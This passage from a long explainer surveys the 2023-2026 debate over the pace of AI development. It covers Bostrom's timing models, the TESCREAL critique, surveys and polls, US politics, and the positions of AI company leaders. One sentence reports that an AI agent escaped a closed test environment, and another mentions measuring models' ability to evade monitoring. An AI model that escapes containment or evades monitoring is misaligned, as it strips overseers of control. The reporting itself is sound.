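Belonging to a movement does not determine whether someone wants AI to go faster either. Some effective altruists do. Those who make one argument for speed would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both answers are consistent with the break-even figure of 7.5 points for a ten-year delay. They favour speed because they think the risk is very low and doubt that a pause would reduce it much.

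Bostrom worked through a more detailed version in his 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody, then building it now gives people more expected years than never building it whenever

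*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

or when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and in later versions he gives extra years less weight as life gets longer.

Most people are choosing between sooner and later, though, rather than between now and never. Let *p* be the current chance of catastrophe, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m₀* and *m₁* the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Bostrom's timing model then implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

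*r p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁*

The left side is how fast waiting lowers the risk. The right side is roughly the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well.

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once because waiting achieves so little. If safety work removes 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, and if it removes 50%, about two and a half years. At 90% the best wait drops to just over a year because the work is soon done. If the starting risk is 50% instead of 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from eight months to about nine years.

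Bostrom, however, overstates the harm of a short wait. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are young enough that they probably have decades left. At the actual death rate, the model's eight-month wait becomes about ten years. The model is therefore more useful for seeing what the answer depends on than for choosing a date.

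He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have an AGI to study but have not released it. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best release date also varies among people who agree on the risks, because somebody who is old or very ill has less time to wait.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

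Anna and Ben counted only people now alive, but Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everybody who might ever live. He estimated that each second's delay in settling the galaxies nearest to ours loses over ten trillion potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

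By that calculation, Anna's 0.1 points would justify waiting a million years, so she should join Ben. She has changed her mind only about whom to count, not about AI. Bostrom said in 2003 that people who count only existing lives should care more about speed, because the technology must arrive before those lives end. His two papers are therefore consistent, although the later one surprised readers who knew him for the earlier one.

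Neither paper gives his final view on timing. He wrote at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse the interests of future generations as well, but had set this aside and might never do it. In a discussion of the paper, he said that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people.

Some accelerationists reject the 2003 argument as it applies to AI. A huge asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but an AI that destroyed humanity would presumably carry on and might settle the galaxies itself. The deaths of eight billion people would be a terrible loss, but the vast future would still happen with different inhabitants. This objection depends on whether those inhabitants' lives would be worth anything. Bostrom has written that replacement by machines without consciousness would be an existential catastrophe,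 as Torres notes in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig). Verdon seems less troubled by replacement. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", but he wants to minimise the risk to "life itself, as a whole", and a galaxy of thriving machines might satisfy that aim. Better estimates of the risk would not settle this disagreement.

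A stronger objection is that nobody can predict how a delay would affect events over millions of years. The 2003 arithmetic works only if the delay permanently lowers the chance of extinction, which a pause does not do if it only moves a catastrophe from 2030 to 2031.

Waiting to launch AGI also makes sense only up to a point, even for people who care about the far future, because a war or an engineered pandemic could come first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these dangers against the one-off risk of launching AGI. In this model, people should stop waiting when safety work no longer lowers the launch risk faster than the other dangers add up. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

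### What pause advocates ask for

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, asks for an international halt to training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, similarly called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement also acknowledged that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity.

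As with the institute's 2023 letter, the decel label fits these people's views on one kind of AI, here superintelligence, and little else. But the 2025 conditions give accelerationists more to worry about. The letter mentioned six months, but the statement has no date, and nobody has said how broad the agreement must be or who would measure it.

Bostrom warns that a temporary moratorium could become permanent, because the people in charge might put off the launch each time the date arrived. If those people were always fairly young and healthy, they would always have a personal reason to wait. He also worries that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, and that one that let chips and algorithms keep improving could end in a sudden, dangerous leap. For these reasons he is more comfortable with a leading company using its head start to take extra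 precautions, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he admits that nobody has much of a lead.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, speaks for people who find Bostrom's calculations reckless. He calls accelerationism abhorrent but qualifies this with "given the present circumstances". He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity because that would amount to a blanket ban, which he thinks even he might find a bit much.

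Requiring consent is different from requiring a low enough risk. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would lengthen their life. Häggström could therefore accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still oppose a launch. An accelerationist might fairly reply that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay, but the kind of vote Häggström wants would include them.

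### The charge that both camps share one ideology

Other critics complained that the two camps were too alike. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings with technology, and longtermists think the far-future effects of our actions are among the things that matter most. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, she and Torres set out to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

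Torres argues that doomers and accelerationists share a vision in which technology brings abundance, immortality and trillions of people living in space. Doomers fear that a badly built AGI would destroy this future, while accelerationists think that caution would only delay it. Andreessen made this argument easier to support by listing "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. After the OpenAI crisis, Torres imagined a map of ideologies five feet across, with e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart. AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, was about three feet from both.

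The technology writer Molly White made a related criticism in *Effective obfuscation* (Citation Needed, November 2023). She wrote that both movements assume a very powerful AGI is imminent, which leaves little room to discuss how AI harms people now. She thought this suited the companies and individuals who stood to profit, and added that there were "far more than two sides". Doctorow (2023), in *The real AI fight*, published the same day as Buterin's essay, likewise described the camps as being in "vigorous agreement" about something stupid.

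In a column for Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman gave a good example of what the debate over speed leaves out. Journalists and researchers had studied a collection of text from 15 million websites that developers used to train AI models. The collection's leading sources included Wikipedia, Google's patent database and English-language newspapers, and Zuckerman saw a strong American and British bias in it. Training the next model a year sooner or later would not correct that bias, because someone has to decide to include other people's knowledge.

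In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that look strange to outsiders, but says a medieval peasant would notice the same about Republicans and Democrats, who agree on elections, free speech and equality before the law. Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

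The analogy explains well how people can share an ideology and still have a real dispute about policy. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the most advanced AI, while Andreessen thinks any delay will kill people, and no government can satisfy both. Torres agrees that the differences are "not trivial" and says they concern how dangerous AGI is and whether governments should regulate it. Those are two of the main questions a legislator would need to decide.

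White's claim that the argument draws attention away from present harms is plausible, but she offers a motive for this without measuring whether it happens. A regulator could investigate both biased algorithms and catastrophic risks. The assumption that AGI is near, which White thought the two movements had simply adopted, is much harder to dismiss in 2026 than it was in 2023.

Torres's own position also fits poorly with the idea that ideology determines policy. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for people to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Torres is therefore a far more literal decelerationist than Yudkowsky, who would like to reach the stars. The two could vote for the same moratorium while disagreeing about almost everything they hoped would follow it.

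## Politics, AI companies and public opinion, 2024 to 2026

Opinion polls can show whether people have separated into two camps since 2023, although they are almost as crude a measure as a vote on a moratorium. If people had separated, most would say that AI development should go "much slower" or "much faster", and few would choose an answer in between. A person's view on speed would also predict their views on regulation, safety research and political parties.

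A simple measure of bunching is the variance of answers on a five-point scale, scored from −2 for "much slower" to 2 for "much faster". The variance is 4 if half the people choose each extreme, 2 if they spread evenly over the five answers, and 0 if everyone gives the same answer.

### Researchers and voters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The survey asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Much slower got 4.8%, somewhat slower 29.9%, the current speed 26.9%, somewhat faster 22.8% and much faster 15.6%. The slower and faster sides were nearly equal, at 35% and 38%, but about four in five people chose one of the three middle answers. With the answers scored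 from 1 to 5, the variance was about 1.3.

AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change of speed affected all projects equally. This assumption removes the worry that a cautious developer would fall behind, but it also kept respondents from expressing a view like Buterin's. Only 15% of the researchers it contacted took part, and they answered three years ago, so the results are more useful as a historical record than as a guide to what researchers think now.

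The respondents' answers to other questions did not divide them into two opposing camps either. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress. Different subsets of the sample answered some questions, but if those subsets were alike, at least half the supporters of more safety research wanted AI to progress at its current speed or faster. Among people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely good.

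The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults in the second half of 2024. Its April 2025 report found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Despite this difference in optimism, similar shares of the two groups (56% of experts and 58% of the public) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

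In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, according to Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Another 27% said "about right", according to the Associated Press's account in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Majorities of both parties answered "too fast", though Democrats were much more likely to do so than Republicans (76% to 54%).

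These results are awkward for supporters of the framing and for some of its critics. Most adults (64%) thought AI was moving too fast, so the public is neither split into two opposing camps nor mostly in a contented middle. It is less clear what people would accept to slow AI down, since the pollsters asked about its pace and not about a pause. About half the same sample considered it very or extremely important for the government to promote technological innovation, so at least one adult in seven or so must have held both views (64 plus 50, minus 100).

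Voters also had no clear preference between the parties on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a large Democratic lead and found that nearly two-thirds of voters favoured regulating AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

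### How American politics took up the framing

Politicians and donors divided into the two camps more readily than voters did. In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, partly because they thought the Biden administration's policies on AI and cryptocurrency would stifle startups. Musk endorsed Trump the same month and became one of his largest donors. But in August Musk supported SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Andreessen's firm opposed, so even Trump's technology donors did not all belong to one camp.

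At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. It promised fewer rules and quicker permits for data centres. It also recommended research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, government testing of the most capable models for national security risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The last recommendation is in line with Buterin's views. The speech fits the accelerationist label much better than the plan does.

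The fight over state laws split both parties. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, turned against it. Trump tried again in December by directing the Justice Department, in an executive order, to challenge state AI laws, and some Republican governors objected. Among California Democrats, a state senator wrote SB 1047, Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed a milder law a year later.

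Campaign money fits the two-camp picture more closely. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026. These donors were paying for opposite results, and a candidate targeted by both sides could not satisfy them with a nuanced position. But the industry funds supported both Republicans and Democrats, so the division did not follow party lines.

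In the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. But AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence that voters chose between two camps on AI. Trump still opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain, although most voters in his own party thought it was moving too fast.

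### The backlash of autumn 2026

Employees of the AI companies had revived the argument that summer. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a series of warnings on Twitter that drew 173 million views. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace.

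Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". Use of all nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts belonged to people with links to Andreessen's firm, Leading the Future or the White House. Trump also posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston thinks the campaign tried to make the mere idea of regulating AI look like extremism.

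Johnston opposes the backlash and searched for accounts that were promoting it, so he was bound to find a hostile camp. His data are good evidence of timing and of who was most vocal, but they can't show how many people agreed. He also found participants with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismissed the safety warnings as company hype. He acknowledges that well-funded groups were promoting the opposing message too.

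The tone had hardened since Verdon spoke of going to the same parties as effective altruists. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, quotes Andreessen calling the core of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", and Verdon calling a residency for makers of AI-risk videos "evil". Clarke says he would pick the accelerationists over the doomers every time, but thinks the accelerationists' enthusiasm strikes people as unhinged. *Hey Dario* (2026), by the editors of the conservative Washington Free Beacon, dismissed Amodei as an "effective altruist" and possibly the country's most annoying chief executive.

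The blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and sent written arguments instead. He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. Any intelligent system, he wrote, solves some problems and not others, and must learn about the world by observation and experiment.

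In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that this is reason enough to expect later models to surpass humans, without a more philosophical argument. He noted that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that models had then learned to do what he thought they might not. Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels are illegal.

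Alexander has much the stronger argument about capabilities. But the claim that a more capable AI will turn on people needs a separate argument about its aims. Pinker's main objection in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) is closer to this point, since he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and attacks the second. The two men disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could share Pinker's estimate and still want strict safety rules, so the two men's bad temper is better evidence of hostility than of two opposed programmes.

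### Four chief executives

According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, the debate "has hardened into warring camps -- and a cautious middle". AFP puts Amodei and Yudkowsky among the doomers, and Andreessen and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, among the accelerationists. It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the middle. That middle is hard to dismiss, since it includes four of the biggest companies in AI. The doomer camp is also very broad if it includes both Amodei, who sells frontier models, and Yudkowsky, who would ban them.

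Amodei's conduct is the most debated. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, boasting to investors of a $30 trillion market, and preparing to go public. A leader who asks everyone to slow down may be protecting a lead. But Amodei has also asked for rules that would bind Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

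Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also let METR, which evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That reason is consistent both with trying to control the pace of AI development and with protecting trade secrets.

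The labels fit Anthropic badly, as the views of one of Amodei's co-founders show. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called himself a "true technology optimist" and then said he was "deeply afraid". By optimism he mostly meant expecting AI to become very powerful soon, and that prospect also frightens him.

Sam Altman's position has shifted more. In 2023 he suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman responded favourably. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he backed independent auditors and shared standards but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI's conduct has also been mixed. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September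 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, but its president had helped to fund the campaign against strict rules.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said less, but he told audiences at Davos in January 2026 that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society. A colleague who signed the July statement named him among the leaders who supported the ability to slow down. Google has still kept racing. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Wanting everyone to slow down together is compatible with moving fast until they do, though it is also a convenient position.

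Huang's words and conduct match best. He said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and he sells the chips that everyone else needs. Even so, Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang also pressed for permission to sell advanced chips to China, the country whose progress Trump gives as the reason not to slow down. The Anthropic investment, by one camp's main supplier in the other camp's best-known company, suggests that the camps are less separate than AFP's headings imply.

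Some people from both camps united against Anthropic in November 2026. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Max Tegmark, who had organised the 2023 pause letter, and Pinker. Their agreement crossed the supposed divide, but it doesn't show that they want the same policy. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop building self-improving AI, while an accelerationist may want it to stop warning about it.

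### A dispute about how to measure a limit

The most direct challenge to the two-camp framing came from OpenAI on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

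Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which comes from how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* words that actually come next. Its loss is

*L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that improves to one in three, the perplexity falls to 3. Under a shared limit, companies would agree not to go below a certain score until people could understand and monitor their models well enough.

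Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he objected to using loss as the measure, because it covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns from text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

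凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. He added that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI with unintended aims. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

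Kaplan's examples make a persuasive case against using loss alone, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested combining it with other measurements. Both men had signed the July statement. They disagreed about how to measure, but both their companies wanted to keep building and to be able to stop. Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. A deal among American companies also would not bind Chinese ones.
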